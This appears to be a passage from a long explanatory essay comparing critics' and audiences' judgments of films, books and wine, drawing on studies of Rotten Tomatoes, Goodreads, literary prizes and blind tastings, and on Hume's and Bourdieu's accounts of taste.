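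New critics can raise a score without anyone changing their mind, but they can't easily account for the whole rise. If 50% of 150 critics like a film and 70% of 50 newcomers do, the newcomers lift the Tomatometer from 50% to 55%. According to The A.V. Club's *Why are Rotten Tomatoes scores getting steadily higher every year?*, the average Tomatometer rose from 46.6% in 2010 to 57.2% about a decade later. If newcomers wrote a quarter of the reviews and the other critics had not changed, about 89% of the newcomers' reviews would have to be positive. The A.V. Club also describes a slow climb over about ten years, which would mean the rise began well before Fandango bought the site.

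Ruimy (2025), in *Study: Rotten Tomatoes Scores Inflated by 13%*, relays a comparison by the newsletter Puck in which Rotten Tomatoes scores rose by 13% between 2014 and 2024, while Metacritic scores rose by only 5%. Ruimy regards the difference as a sign of inflation. But Rotten Tomatoes counts positive reviews, so a small change in critics' marks can produce a large change in its score. Suppose critics give a typical film 58 out of 100 on average, with a standard deviation of 20, and 60 counts as positive. If the average rises by 5%, to 60.9, the share of positive reviews rises from 46% to 52%, an increase of 13%. The two sites could therefore have recorded the same change in critics' opinions, which may mean that critics in general became kinder or that films improved.

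In any case, rising Tomatometers concern the score gap. They don't show that critics and audiences have come to prefer different films.

Whether critics or audiences score films higher depends on which films are included. Bloomberg found in 2022 that, among each year's top-grossing films, critics' scores were falling further below audience scores. In *What does the growing divide on Rotten Tomatoes mean?*, McMahon (2022) examined 7,350 films with at least a middling number of reviews. In this larger group, critics' scores had risen above the audience's since 2010. When he divided the films since 2000 into tenths by US box office revenue, audiences gave higher scores in the top tenth and critics gave higher scores in the bottom two.

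Both results are to be expected given how the films were chosen. A film can't become a top-ten hit without a large audience, so a list of hits leaves out many of the films that audiences disliked. Critics also seek out small films at festivals and may champion the ones they love. McMahon found that the disagreement since 1998 was greatest around 2004 and 2005, when audiences scored films higher than critics did, not in 2022 as Bloomberg had claimed.

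Recent trends in Rotten Tomatoes' audience scores are even harder to interpret, because the older scores come from anyone who voted and many of the newer ones come from verified ticket buyers. Follows avoided this problem by using IMDb. His results are good evidence that agreement weakened between 2000 and 2019, at least partly because cinemas changed what they showed, but much weaker evidence that critics and audiences now react differently to the same kind of film.

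### Differences by genre and gender

Critics and audiences have similar preferences among genres. Follows found that both groups rated documentaries, historical films and biographies highest, and horror and thrillers near the bottom. Critics were relatively keener on documentaries, historical films and westerns, and audiences on action, thrillers and science fiction.

On Rotten Tomatoes, the average gaps between critic and audience scores are fairly small. The Stochastic Parrot found that critics scored documentaries 7.5 points higher than audiences did, while audiences scored comedies 4.3 points higher than critics did. Horror also scored slightly higher with critics, although *Five Nights at Freddy's 2* scored higher with audiences. One explanation is that fans of a famous game rate its film adaptation generously, while the audience for an ordinary horror film is harder to please.

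Readers can compare a particular film's gap with these averages. If a documentary scores 88% with critics and 80% with audiences, the gap is normal for the genre and needs no explanation. For a comedy, the same gap is about 12 points from the average, but individual films vary so much that even this difference may not mean anything.

Gender could influence a crowd score, since men cast most IMDb votes. Women submit about 21% of the ratings for the average film and 18% when the lead actor is a man. Suppose that women give a romantic drama 8 out of 10 on average and men give it 6. If 21% of the voters are women, the average is 6.4, but with equal numbers of men and women it would be 7.0. A film that appeals mainly to women can therefore score lower on IMDb than it would with a balanced audience, and a critic who gives it 7 may seem to be overrating it.

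Gender does not generally explain the gaps between audience and critic scores well. Follows found no link between the gender of critics or voters and the decline in their agreement. In Wallisch and Whritner's study, men agreed with one another slightly more than women did, but agreement was low within both groups, and neither gender nor age made much difference. Their sample was mostly young, so the result for age is less certain. A viewer's ratings of twenty films she has already seen are a much better guide to which films she will enjoy than her age and gender.

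## Reader ratings, literary prizes and critics of books

Books have no critic score as widely used as the Tomatometer, so researchers mostly compare readers' ratings with other signs of expert approval, such as prizes, university reading lists and scholarly articles. Readers and experts often seem to disagree about novels, partly because a prize changes who reads a novel, which can lower its ratings even if earlier readers don't change their minds.

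### What a prize does to a novel's ratings

After Julian Barnes won the Booker Prize in 2011 for *The Sense of an Ending*, sales of the novel soared but its Goodreads ratings began a long decline, according to a news report reposted by the blog Mismatched Bookends (2014). Balázs Kovács and Amanda Sharkey found the same pattern more generally in *The Paradox of Publicity* (2014). They compared thousands of Goodreads reviews of 64 English-language books, in 32 pairs, published between 2007 and 2011. One book in each pair had won a prestigious award, such as the Booker or the National Book Award, and the other had been shortlisted but lost. The winners' average ratings fell by about a quarter of a star in the two years after the award, Dawn reported. The shortlisted books' ratings stayed fairly steady.

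A difference of a quarter of a star greatly affects how a novel ranks on Goodreads. *Effects of Complexity and Publicity in Reader Polarization* (Bizzoni, Nielbo and Feldkamp, 2025) gives average ratings for 7,939 novels, with a mean of 3.77 and a standard deviation of 0.34. If those averages follow a bell curve, a novel rated 3.77 ranks in the middle, and one rated 3.52 ranks below about 77% of the others.

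If ratings generally sank as books aged, or if Goodreads users were tiring of serious fiction, the shortlisted books' ratings should have fallen too, so the comparison rules out both explanations for the winners' decline. But it can't show whether the winners' readers had become harsher or different people were now reading the winners.

Kovács and Sharkey predicted how much each reader would like a book from the reader's past ratings of other books in the same genre (Chicago Booth Review, 2014). Someone who usually gave literary novels two stars, for example, would get a low prediction for another literary novel. Among people who rated the books before the prize announcement, future winners and losers had equal predicted ratings, but among those who rated them afterwards, the winners' predicted ratings were lower.

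The prediction doesn't use the reader's opinion of the prizewinner, so disappointment with the book cannot have lowered it. The winners must have attracted more people who tend not to enjoy that type of book. Here is how the calculation might look for one pair, with invented figures:

| | Winner, before | Winner, after | Shortlisted, before | Shortlisted, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual average | 4.00 | 3.75 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
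| Average predicted from readers' past ratings | 3.90 | 3.75 | 3.90 | 3.90 |

The winner's actual rating falls by 0.25 and its predicted rating by 0.15. The change in readership accounts for 0.15 of the actual fall, and the remaining 0.10 needs another explanation.

Kovács and Sharkey suggest that some readers like a book less when many other people are reading it, which they call the snob effect. Sharkey told Chicago Booth Review that when they controlled for both the book's growing popularity and the shift in readers' tastes in their statistical model, the negative effect of winning a prize disappeared.

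The evidence for snobbery is weaker than the evidence for a change of readership. Past ratings of a genre can't fully capture a person's taste, since someone may love literary novels in general but dislike Barnes. If a prize brings in many such readers, their low ratings will arrive just as the book becomes popular, and in the model they will look like snobs.

University of Chicago Magazine's *Reading into reviews* gives a third explanation from the study, that an award raises expectations and so leaves readers more easily disappointed. There is some evidence for this from films, as HEC Paris' *When Oscar nominations make audiences harsher* describes similar disappointment after Oscar nominations, mainly among users who have posted few ratings. The researcher, Rossi, thinks people who go to the cinema once a year rely on the nomination to decide what to watch. But they may also just be the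 wrong audience for the film, the same problem Kovács and Sharkey found with prizewinning books.

The jury's decision can therefore create a gap between the jury and the crowd. Two novels might have equal ratings before the announcement, but two years later the winner might be rated a quarter of a star lower than the other. A shopper who sees only the later ratings could conclude that the jury picked the worse book. A researcher who compares prizes with current Goodreads ratings will find less agreement than there was when the jury met.

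The earlier score is not necessarily correct. The first people to rate a novel often chose it because they already liked the author, whereas later raters include people who bought it because it won a prize. Readers who have enjoyed Barnes's other novels should probably give more weight to the early ratings, and those considering the book only because it won, to the later ones. When any crowd score rises or falls, it is worth checking whether the raters changed too.

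Shanahan (2021), in *Negative Positivity*, extended this research to a wider range of prizes, including more commercial and genre-specific ones. She analysed their effects on sales and Goodreads ratings, and what readers wrote in popular reviews of the winners. Genre prizes are a useful test of Kovács and Sharkey's explanation because a prize for crime fiction should mostly attract people who already read crime fiction. If mismatched readers are the main reason ratings fall after a prize, the winner's ratings should fall less than a Booker winner's. The written reviews are useful because a reader who resents the hype and one who finds the plot slow can give the same star rating.

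### How much a stranger's rating is worth

Rosenbusch and Korthals (2025), in *Are some books better than others?*, measured how much ratings depend on the book and how much on the reader. They picked Goodreads users at random and collected up to twenty reviews from each, which gave them 566,121 ratings of 49,674 books from 67,012 readers. They fitted a model with a separate baseline for each book and each reader. Differences between books accounted for 3.5% of the variation in ratings, while differences between readers accounted for 30.3%. They had expected books to account for 5% to 9%, based on earlier research into how funny people find written jokes. They conclude that someone looking for an enjoyable book should give no weight to a stranger's opinion.

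The 30% mostly measures differences in how generously readers rate, rather than differences in taste. Suppose Ana gives three novels 5, 5 and 4 stars, and Ben gives the same novels 3, 3 and 2. They agree about which novel is worst, yet about four fifths of the variation in their ratings comes from Ana being more generous. In the Goodreads data, differences in taste are part of the remaining 66%, which neither baseline explains and which also includes passing moods and careless clicks.

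How generously a reader rates books overall doesn't affect which of two books they prefer, so the last column below leaves it out. The column is a new calculation, dividing the book's share by the total minus the reader's share.

| Ratings included | Book's share | Reader's share | Book's share without generosity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3.5% | 30.3% | 5.1% |
| Fiction only | 3.2% | 29.6% | 4.6% |
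| Excluding readers who gave every book the same rating | 4.3% | 23.1% | 5.6% |
| Readers who had already liked at least two books in the genre | 3.9% | 22.6% | 5.0% |
| Experienced reviewers | 7.7% | 18.2% | 9.4% |
| Written reviews, classified as positive or negative | 4.1% | 13.9% | 4.8% |

Only the experienced reviewers stand out. Fans of a genre agree about its books no more than readers in general agree about books. Goodreads doesn't check that people have read what they rate, but this probably isn't why the book's share is so low. The figure is similar for written reviews, and people who write a review have usually read the book.

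Rosenbusch and Korthals counted people as experienced if they had rated more than ten books and written more than five reviews. These 5,464 people are active amateurs, not trained critics. They may agree more because practice makes people better judges, but they may also take more care over their ratings or have more in common with one another than Goodreads users in general.

The same figures show how much averaging helps. The book's share of the variation is also the correlation between two readers' ratings of the same book, here 0.035. The Spearman–Brown formula then gives the reliability of an average, and the square root of the reliability times 0.035 gives its correlation with one further reader's rating:

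| Ratings averaged | Reliability, all readers | Correlation with one reader | Reliability, experienced reviewers | Correlation with one experienced reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 0.27 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.19 |
| 100 | 0.79 | 0.17 | 0.89 | 0.26 |
| 1,000 | 0.97 | 0.19 | 0.99 | 0.28 |
| No limit | 1.00 | 0.19 | 1.00 | 0.28 |

A single stranger's rating is therefore worth almost nothing. The average of a thousand ratings is a good measure of what Goodreads readers in general think, since another thousand readers of the same kind would put the books in almost the same order. But even a perfectly reliable average would correlate at only about 0.19 with one reader's rating, so it is a poor guide to whether that reader will enjoy the book.

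A correlation of 0.19 still gives a reader some guidance. Suppose that a reader picks two books at random and that ratings follow a bell curve without ties. The reader will prefer the book that a single stranger rated higher about 52% of the time. With a perfectly reliable average rating, the reader will prefer the higher-rated book about 57% of the time, or about 74% if one book is two standard deviations above the mean and the other is two below. Goodreads scores are a reasonable basis for avoiding the worst-rated books, but not for choosing a 4.1 over a 4.0.

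In the journal version of *Are Some Books Better Than Others?*, Rosenbusch and Korthals (2026) write that the average response to a book is "not predictive" of a random reader's enjoyment. "Barely predictive" would be more accurate, at least for a book with hundreds of ratings. The earlier version made the "not predictive" claim about a book's contents.

Readers seem to agree about books much less than viewers agree about films. Two viewers' ratings correlated at 0.26 in Wallisch and Whritner's study, while the comparable figure for books is about 0.05 after removing differences in readers' generosity. Taste in books may be more personal, but the data also differ. Many people had seen the films, whereas the Goodreads data include thousands of books that attract only people who expect to like them. A dull book about steam engines might get four stars from steam enthusiasts and have no other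 readers. If people had to read books at random, that book's average rating would probably fall, and the share of variation in ratings due to which book is being rated could well be larger than 3.5%.

Rosenbusch and Korthals also examined whether reviewers of the same book raise the same points. They had a language model label 26,699 fiction reviews by whether the reviewer mentioned, for example, the characters or feeling bored. A reviewer was about 1.5 times as likely to mention feeling addicted to a book if another reviewer of that book had done so, and twice as likely if they had mentioned it in their own review of a different book. Rosenbusch and Korthals suggest that readers may apply different criteria altogether, rather than giving different weights to the same ones.

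They accept that good recommendations are still possible if a system knows an individual's preferences well enough, as with Wallisch's "movie-twin".

### Judging novels without the author's name

Goodreads users nearly always know who wrote a book and often know whether it has won a prize. In *Results of a Single Blind Literary Taste Test*, van Cranenburgh and Koolen (2020) withheld this information from readers of passages from eight Dutch novels. Each passage was 250 words from the start of a chapter other than the first, with the main characters' names reduced to initials. Forty-eight people from the researchers' social networks, ranging from casual to enthusiastic readers, rated how literary each passage was from 1 to 7, without being given a definition of "literary".

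They compared the results with the Dutch National Reader Survey, completed in 2013 by a Dutch research project called The Riddle of Literary Quality. The survey had almost 14,000 respondents and covered 401 recent novels, using the same scale from 1 ("definitely not literary") to 7 ("highly literary"). Respondents saw only each novel's author and title, and relied on memory to rate the ones they had read.

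| Author and novel | Genre | Author's gender | Average blind rating | Survey rank out of 401 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mortier, *Godenslaap* | Literary | Male | 5.8 | 2 |
| Durlacher, *De Held* | Literary | Female | 4.9 | 56 |
| Dijkzeul, *Gouden Bergen* | Suspense | Female | 4.7 | 156 |
| Den Tex, *Wachtwoord* | Suspense | Male | 4.6 | 147 |
| Smit, *Vloed* | Literary | Female | 4.3 | 103 |
| Van der Heijden, *Tonio* | Literary | Male | 4.3 | 7 |
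| Dorrestein, *De stiefmoeder* | Literary | Female | 4.0 | 64 |
| Appel, *Van twee kanten* | Suspense | Male | 3.4 | 184 |

The same novels came top and bottom in both rankings. On the published figures, the correlation between the rankings is about 0.5, but two unrelated rankings of eight novels would produce one at least this far from zero more than a fifth of the time. The result also depends entirely on the top and bottom novels, because without Mortier and Appel the correlation for the other six is slightly negative. With 48 raters, the averages are too imprecise to rank the novels between 4.3 and 4.7 reliably, so blind readers may agree with the survey only about the clearest cases.

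Two of the three suspense novels did better than three of the five literary ones. In the survey, some people explained low ratings with comments such as "It's a suspense novel", so hiding the genre may have removed a prejudice. Specialist juries had already recognised both authors. Den Tex has won the Gouden Strop, the best-known Dutch award for suspense novels, three times, and Dijkzeul has been nominated several times.

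The survey also revealed a difference by gender. The Riddle of Literary Quality's *The Riddle in PLOS One* reports that respondents did not consider novels by women to be of high literary quality. Among literary novels, those by women scored 0.5 points lower on average than those by men. In the blind test, van Cranenburgh and Koolen found a less pronounced gap, and the averages across all eight novels were almost equal, at about 4.5 for both. But the survey's 0.5-point gap is for literary novels only, and among the five literary novels in the blind test the gap was 0.65, with women averaging 4.4 and men 5.05. Mortier's passage accounts for this whole gap, since the only other literary novel by a man scored 4.3. Five novels are far too few to show whether hiding the author's name helps women.

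Besides leaving out the names, the blind test gave raters only a short passage, which mainly shows a writer's style. Someone who has read the whole novel also judges its plot. One reviewer, for example, found the plot of Dijkzeul's novel predictable, which could have lowered its survey rating but not its blind rating. Van Cranenburgh and Koolen compare the task to judging a wine by tasting a drop of it. With so little text to judge, raters may also have stayed near the middle of the scale, which would shrink the gaps between genres even if nobody was prejudiced.

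The choice of passage could matter too. Dorrestein's includes a sudden comparison with the video game character Mrs Pacman, which one participant cited as a reason for giving a 6 and another as a reason for giving a 1. Several people thought Den Tex's passage was less literary because it mentioned football. Participants often noticed the same things but disagreed about whether they improved the writing.

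A novel's text seems to contain a lot of information about how literary people will judge it to be. One computer model, trained on survey ratings and using much longer extracts, explained 61% of the variation in the ratings of novels that were not in its training data. Reputation could still matter. If respondents marked down suspense novels for their genre, a model could learn to recognise suspense writing and give it low scores as well.

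A better test would show two groups the same passages but give only one group the authors' names. Van Cranenburgh and Koolen propose this as a next step. Their earlier plan, *The Literary Pepsi Challenge*, was to recruit people with literary affinity or expertise and ask them which of two passages was more literary. Comparing passages in pairs would avoid the problem of cautious raters who give everything a 4.

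### Goodreads, the canon and scholars

Novels that universities teach tend to be harder to read than those Goodreads users rate highly. Bizzoni, Feldkamp and colleagues (2024), in *Good Books are Complex Matters*, studied 9,089 novels published in the United States between 1880 and 2000. They counted 618 as canonical, either because the novel was in the Penguin Classics series or because its author appeared in the Norton Anthology or often on English literature syllabuses. They also identified bestsellers, novels by Nobel laureates and novels longlisted for the Pulitzer Prize or the National Book Award.

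One measure was perplexity, which is high when a language model predicts the next word poorly. Canonical novels and those by Nobel laureates had the highest perplexity. Bestsellers and novels with average Goodreads ratings above 3.8 were more predictable than usual. Canonical novels also had the most demanding vocabulary and sentences, and used more nouns relative to verbs.

These features identify canonical novels better than they identify popular ones. When the researchers trained a program on equal numbers of canonical and other novels, it classified 75% of new examples correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. For high and low Goodreads ratings, it was right only 64% of the time. One reason is that the cut-off of 3.8 puts novels rated 3.79 and 3.81 in different groups, though their ratings are practically the same. An accuracy of 64% is too low to conclude that Goodreads users simply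 prefer easy books.

In a 2025 study of 7,939 of these novels, Bizzoni and colleagues found that canonical novels had more ratings than others but not higher average scores, and that readers disagreed more about them. More complex novels also divided readers more, even after allowing for publicity. Aarhus University's *The book only gets 3 stars, but is considered great literature* gives *Ulysses* and *Lolita* as examples of acclaimed books whose middling scores can hide strong, opposing reactions.

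Some of this disagreement follows from the arithmetic of a five-star scale. A novel with an average rating of 4.5 can have a standard deviation of at most about 1.3, because most of its ratings must be near the top. A novel with an average of 3.0 can have a standard deviation of up to 2.0. Ratings can therefore vary more for lower-rated novels, so showing that canonical novels are especially divisive would require comparing them with other novels that have the same average.

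Canonical novels may have the same problem as prizewinners, because students are assigned books that many of them would never have chosen, such as *Ulysses*. Low ratings from these students show that they didn't enjoy the book, but don't show that people who enjoy difficult modernist fiction disagree with the professors who assigned it.

Public Books' *Who Cares about Literary Prizes?* (2019) compared prizes with the attention that 439 novels published since 2000 had received from readers, scholars and teachers. The novels came from five lists, including annual bestsellers, Goodreads users' favourites and a critics' panel's choices for New York Magazine. The table gives medians:

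| Prize record | Goodreads ratings | Scholarly articles and books mainly about the novel | University syllabuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| No nomination | About 48,500 | 0 | 0 |
| Nominated for at least one prize | About 56,000 | 17 | 3.5 |
| Won a prize | About 98,500 | 23 | 15 |

Nominated novels get much more attention from scholars than novels without a nomination, but only about 15% more ratings from readers. Winners get about twice as many ratings as novels without a nomination. Readers therefore seem to notice mainly the winner, while scholars also pay attention to the shortlist.

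The 15% probably understates how much more widely people read shortlisted novels than ordinary ones. Many of the novels without a nomination were on the lists because they were bestsellers or Goodreads favourites, and a typical novel has far fewer than 48,500 ratings. The figures also can't show how much of the attention is due to prizes, because juries may choose novels that scholars would have studied anyway.

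These figures are counts of ratings, not averages. Kovács and Sharkey's results suggest that a prize can double the number of people who rate a novel while lowering its average rating. Prize judges and readers then appear to agree when a researcher uses the number of ratings, but not when the researcher uses the average.

### Newspaper reviewers

Few studies directly compare readers' scores with the judgments of newspaper reviewers. Newspapers rarely print a score with a book review, so a researcher would first have to convert each review into a number, as Metacritic's staff do for some film reviews. *Literary value in the era of big data* compares how much critical distance professional and non-professional reviewers keep, not whether they like the same books.

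The New York Magazine list is one of the few sources of critics' choices. Its panel ranked Helen DeWitt's *The Last Samurai* first, but none of the other four lists in the Public Books study included it. The disagreement is striking, but one novel can't show how far critics and readers agree in general.

Prize juries publish a winner and a shortlist but not a mark for every book they read. Researchers therefore can't use juries in place of critics to estimate a corrected correlation for books comparable to the 0.73 for films.

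## Whether expert judgment is better or only different

Even if researchers had a corrected correlation for books, it would show only how far critics and readers differ, not which group judges better. Philosophers, sociologists and economists disagree about that. No experiment can fully settle the question, but some of their claims can be tested. The evidence suggests that experts are better at particular tasks, such as categorising wines, and that their early verdicts give some indication of which works will last. It gives much less reason to think that people whose tastes differ from the experts' are mistaken.

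### Practised judges as the standard

The classic case for experts is David Hume's 1757 essay *Of the Standard of Taste*. Hume starts from a conflict within common sense. People say there is no disputing about tastes, because a feeling isn't a claim about the world and so can't be false. But the same people would laugh at anyone who ranked John Ogilby, a minor poet, alongside Milton.

Hume's explanation is that some people perceive more of what is in a work. He illustrates it with a story from *Don Quixote* about two of Sancho Panza's kinsmen, who taste wine from a large cask. Both call it good, but one says it tastes slightly of leather and the other says it tastes of iron. Everyone laughs at them until the cask is emptied, revealing an old key on a leather thong at the bottom.

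According to Hume, a true judge of art needs good sense and a delicate taste, must have practised and compared many works, and must be free of prejudice. He thinks few people qualify, and he takes the "joint verdict" of those who do as the standard of taste. He still allows for some disagreements in which neither side is wrong. A reader may prefer Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty, and a gap between young viewers and middle-aged critics may likewise reflect age rather than error.

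Critics call this theory circular, because good art is whatever true judges endorse, and true judges are the people who endorse good art. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Aesthetics* explains that more recent interpretations follow Peter Kivy, who argued in 1967 that the five qualities identify a judge without reference to his verdicts. But this leads to a regress, because someone has to decide whether the judge's taste is delicate enough and whether he has made the right comparisons, and that person's judgment may need defending too.

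The regress is less serious for some of the qualities than for others. We can count how many Bordeaux wines a critic has tasted, and a blind tasting removes one important source of prejudice. Good sense is much harder to test without relying on someone else's good sense.

The story of the key has another weakness. It proves that the kinsmen detected leather and iron, but not that these tastes made the wine worse. Some drinkers like a hint of leather in an old red wine. An expert can therefore identify the tastes in a wine correctly without settling whether anyone should like it.

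### Taste as a sign of social position

In *Distinction* (1984), the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu drew on research in France between 1963 and 1968 to look for the social conditions that produce people's tastes. According to the summary in the University of Alberta's *Bourdieu 1984*, he linked preferences in art to preferences in food, sport and hairstyles, and argued that together they indicate a person's social standing. He wrote, "Taste classifies, and it classifies the classifier." In the book's conclusion, *Classes and Classifications*, he describes taste as a "sense of one's place" that guides people towards the goods that suit their position.

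Kersten and Bielby's *Film Discourse on the Praised and Acclaimed* discusses critics in terms of two ways of valuing films. Viewers with an educated "pure gaze" concentrate on form and distance themselves from anything common or easy, while those with a popular aesthetic value familiarity and characters they can identify with. Critics who have learned the pure gaze could all admire a slow, ambiguous film and dismiss a crowd-pleaser without noticing anything the audience missed.

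The link with other preferences is the best reason to take this view seriously. If people liked difficult novels only because they perceived more in them, it would be odd if they also shared a taste in sport and hairstyles. But the origin of a taste doesn't show whether it is a good one. Wealthy parents may pay for piano lessons because they care about status, and their daughter may then hear things in a sonata that other people miss.

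The division between the two kinds of taste may also have become less sharp since the 1960s. Kersten and Bielby cite research showing that elites enjoy popular culture as well as high culture. They also analysed nearly 200 reviews from four British and American newspapers, covering the 2007 films most recognised by the public, the industry or critics. The reviewers used both popular and artistic criteria. This counts against a strict division, but a follower of Bourdieu could reply that being at ease with both kinds of culture is now a sign of status.

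### Enjoyment as the measure

The economist Victor Ginsburgh observes in *Awards, Success and Aesthetic Quality in the Arts* (2003) that philosophers typically rely on experts to establish quality, while economists often argue that consumers' choices are a better measure. The economists' view is a form of consumer sovereignty. If a dinner wine is meant to give pleasure, the drinker is the best judge of whether it did.

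Purchases are an imperfect guide to what people enjoy, because people usually choose a bottle or a film before trying it, and advertising influences them. Ratings avoid that problem, but there may be no correct score for their average to approach. The philosopher Barry Smith (2019), in *Getting More Out of Wine*, compares wine apps with Francis Galton's example of a crowd guessing the weight of a bull at a fair. The average guess comes close because the bull has a true weight and individual errors cancel out. If every opinion of a wine is equally valid, there are no errors to cancel. Smith therefore says the average shows the crowd's preference rather than its wisdom.

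This is a good objection to treating a crowd score as the truth about a wine, but not to using it as a forecast. An average of 4.2 can help predict whether the next drinker will enjoy the wine, even though it can't show that a drinker who hates the wine is mistaken.

Smith also doubts that experienced users of CellarTracker are just recording what they like. In Vox's comparison, their scores had a rank correlation of 0.576 with the Wine Advocate's for 9,919 Californian wines, and 0.424 with Jancis Robinson's for 1,099. The scores tended to converge as the wines got better, which he takes as a sign that the users were judging quality. The users may also have read the critics' scores first.

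### Why agreement doesn't prove accuracy

Wine critics agree fairly well about Bordeaux, with an average correlation of 0.60 in one set of ratings. This could be because they perceive the same qualities in the wine or because they were taught the same standards. If ten critics all learned from the same teacher that a good red must be tannic, they will agree about a tannic red whether or not the teacher was right.

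Suppose that each critic's score combines the wine's real quality, habits that all the critics share, and individual noise, and that these three are unrelated. The correlation between two critics is then the share of variation due to quality plus the share due to shared habits. All three rows below give 0.60:

| Quality | Shared habits | Noise | Correlation between two critics | Correlation between a very large panel's average and quality |
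|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 40% | 0.60 | 0.91 |
| 30% | 30% | 40% | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| 10% | 50% | 40% | 0.60 | 0.41 |

The panel in the last row is just as reliable as the one in the first, but a much worse guide to quality. Adding more critics from the same background averages out their individual errors but not the habits they share. Crowds have the same problem when everyone has seen the same label or advertisement. We need evidence other than the critics' agreement to tell the rows apart.

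### Whether experts notice more

Wine experts may not perceive much more than lay people do. In Weil's triangle tests, wine professionals did only slightly better than amateurs given the same Bordeaux, and Hodgson's competition judges often gave different scores to wine from the same bottle. Smith cites studies by Ballester and Danner, each with colleagues, indicating that novices can tell wines apart as well as experts can but don't know it. Experts are, however, better at sorting wines into categories and remembering them.

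Experts' categories can also mislead them. Smith describes an experiment by Morrot and colleagues in which experts and novices described a white wine and a red. A week later they got two glasses of the same white, one of them coloured red with a tasteless, odourless dye. Both groups used red-wine words for the aroma of the dyed wine. This shows that knowledge can override perception, but it doesn't prove that experts can't smell the difference between red and white, since the colour gave them a strong reason to expect red.

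Wine expertise therefore seems to consist more of knowledge and memory than of a sharper palate. Hume could accept this, because practice and comparison are among his five qualities of a good critic. A follower of Bourdieu would reply that people get their categories from schooling. Someone who cares only about enjoyment could agree that experts notice more and still ask why a drinker should want to notice more.

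A modern version of the key would be a fairer test of perception. Researchers could add tiny, known amounts of a substance to some glasses of wine and ask experts and novices which glasses contained it. To find out whether the substance was a flaw, they would have to ask separately which glass people preferred.

Expert judgment might also be shown to be better if it tracked a fact that doesn't depend on opinion, such as the weather. Critics' scores for Bordeaux follow the weather more closely than Vivino ratings do, but the critics knew the vintage when they tasted, which may have influenced their scores. Good weather also counts in a wine's favour only because people like what it does to the grapes, so this test can't show whose taste is right.

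### How taste changes with experience

If experts have simply learned to perceive more, other people's tastes should move towards theirs with practice. *From Amateurs to Connoisseurs* (McAuley and Leskovec, 2013) used about 15 million ratings from two beer sites, the wine site CellarTracker, and Amazon's film and fine food sections to study how tastes change. Its "experts" were users whom a statistical model had placed at the highest of five experience levels, rather than professionals.

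The model doesn't simply count reviews. It works as follows:

1. Fit a separate recommender system to the ratings at each level.
2. Reassign each user's ratings to the levels that predict them best, without ever letting the user move down a level.
3. Repeat both steps until the assignments stop changing.

Some users start at a high level, and others never reach one. On users' most recent ratings, the model's squared errors were on average 14% smaller than a standard recommender system's and 10% smaller than those of a model in which the whole community's taste changed together. General fashion therefore can't explain all of the change. Two people at the same level tended to rate alike even if they had posted years apart.

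On the beer site RateBeer, beginners rated almost all lagers higher than experienced users did, and experienced users gave higher ratings to almost all strong ales, which are hoppier and more bitter. The differences reached half a star. Experienced users also agreed more closely with one another about the same product.

McAuley and Leskovec found that experienced users rated products with high averages higher than beginners did, and products with low averages lower. The pattern was clearest for beer on RateBeer and films on Amazon, and absent for wine on CellarTracker. They conclude that the two groups like and dislike the same things, and that experienced users are just more extreme. Both groups dislike Bud Light, for example, but experienced users dislike it more.

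The comparison with average ratings can't establish this, because experienced users write many of the ratings in the average. Imagine two beers on a site where 70% of the ratings come from experienced users:

| Beer | Beginners | Experienced users | Site average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong ale | 3.50 | 4.00 | 3.85 |
| Lager | 4.00 | 3.50 | 3.65 |

The two groups prefer different beers, but the beer with the higher average is still the one that experienced users like more than beginners do, as in the real data. The published pattern could therefore hide some reversals of taste.

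The study also can't show that experience moves taste in only one direction, because that assumption is built into its model. A user who went back to lager after a few years of bitter ales could not be assigned a lower experience level. Users who gained experience slowly were more likely to leave the sites, so some of the difference between levels may come from who stayed.

Hume would expect people to discover more in strong ales as they practise. On Bourdieu's account, newcomers learn which beers the community respects, and those who don't fit in leave. Researchers could test these explanations by giving beginners a year of blind tastings without access to anyone else's ratings. If the beginners' preferences still moved towards those of experienced users, copying would be a poor explanation.

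McAuley and Leskovec aim to recommend what a person will enjoy now, and they avoid claiming that experienced users are better or more accurate. This aim fits consumer sovereignty well. A beginner who likes lager should get lager, even if he'll probably prefer something else in three years.

### Whether early verdicts last

For Hume, lasting admiration is the best evidence of excellence, because fashion and envy fade. He notes that Homer pleased Athens and Rome and still pleased Paris and London two thousand years later. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, his standard is the consensus of qualified judges over time and across cultures, not the verdict of today's critics. A film's Tomatometer score on opening weekend therefore doesn't meet it. One of Hume's own verdicts has aged badly. He thought it as absurd to call John Bunyan the equal of Joseph Addison as to call Ogilby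 the equal of Milton, but Bunyan's *The Pilgrim's Progress* is now probably better known than anything by Addison.

Ginsburgh tested early verdicts on films from 1950 to 1980 by comparing awards with three lists of the greatest films compiled in the late 1990s: one from a poll of more than 1,500 people in the American film community, one from a poll of critics and one by the critic Leonard Maltin. In 18 of the 31 years, the Oscar for best picture did not go to the film later judged the best. In 1952 it went to *The Greatest Show on Earth*, which is on none of the lists, while *Singin' in the Rain*, which is on all three, wasn't nominated.

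Ginsburgh concludes that prizes often predict lasting quality poorly, but the Academy did better than that suggests. It picked the later favourite in 13 years, while a random choice among five nominees would have picked it in about six at most. Only 4 of the New York Film Critics Circle's 29 winners were on all three lists, compared with about 8 of the 31 Oscar winners. The Academy may have had an advantage in this comparison because one of the lists came from the same film community.

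Ginsburgh found no sign that Booker Prize juries could pick the best book from a shortlist. He counted how many editions of each winner and shortlisted title from 1969 to 1982 were published 11 to 20 years after the prize. Three of the 14 winners did better than the shortlisted titles, nine did worse and two tied. If a winner had to beat every other title on a list of about five, chance alone would produce roughly three such winners. However, the number of editions partly measures demand, and a prize can attract readers who don't enjoy the book.

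In *On the perceived quality of movies* (1999), the economists Ginsburgh and Weyers studied films from 1950 to 1970 and found that judgments made at the Cannes festival, and to a lesser degree by the Academy, did not last, while consumers seemed consistent over time. This favours consumer sovereignty, although neither consistent nor shared preferences prove that a judgment is accurate. In *Nominees, winners, and losers* (2013), they suggest that juries should choose about five nominees and reward them all equally.

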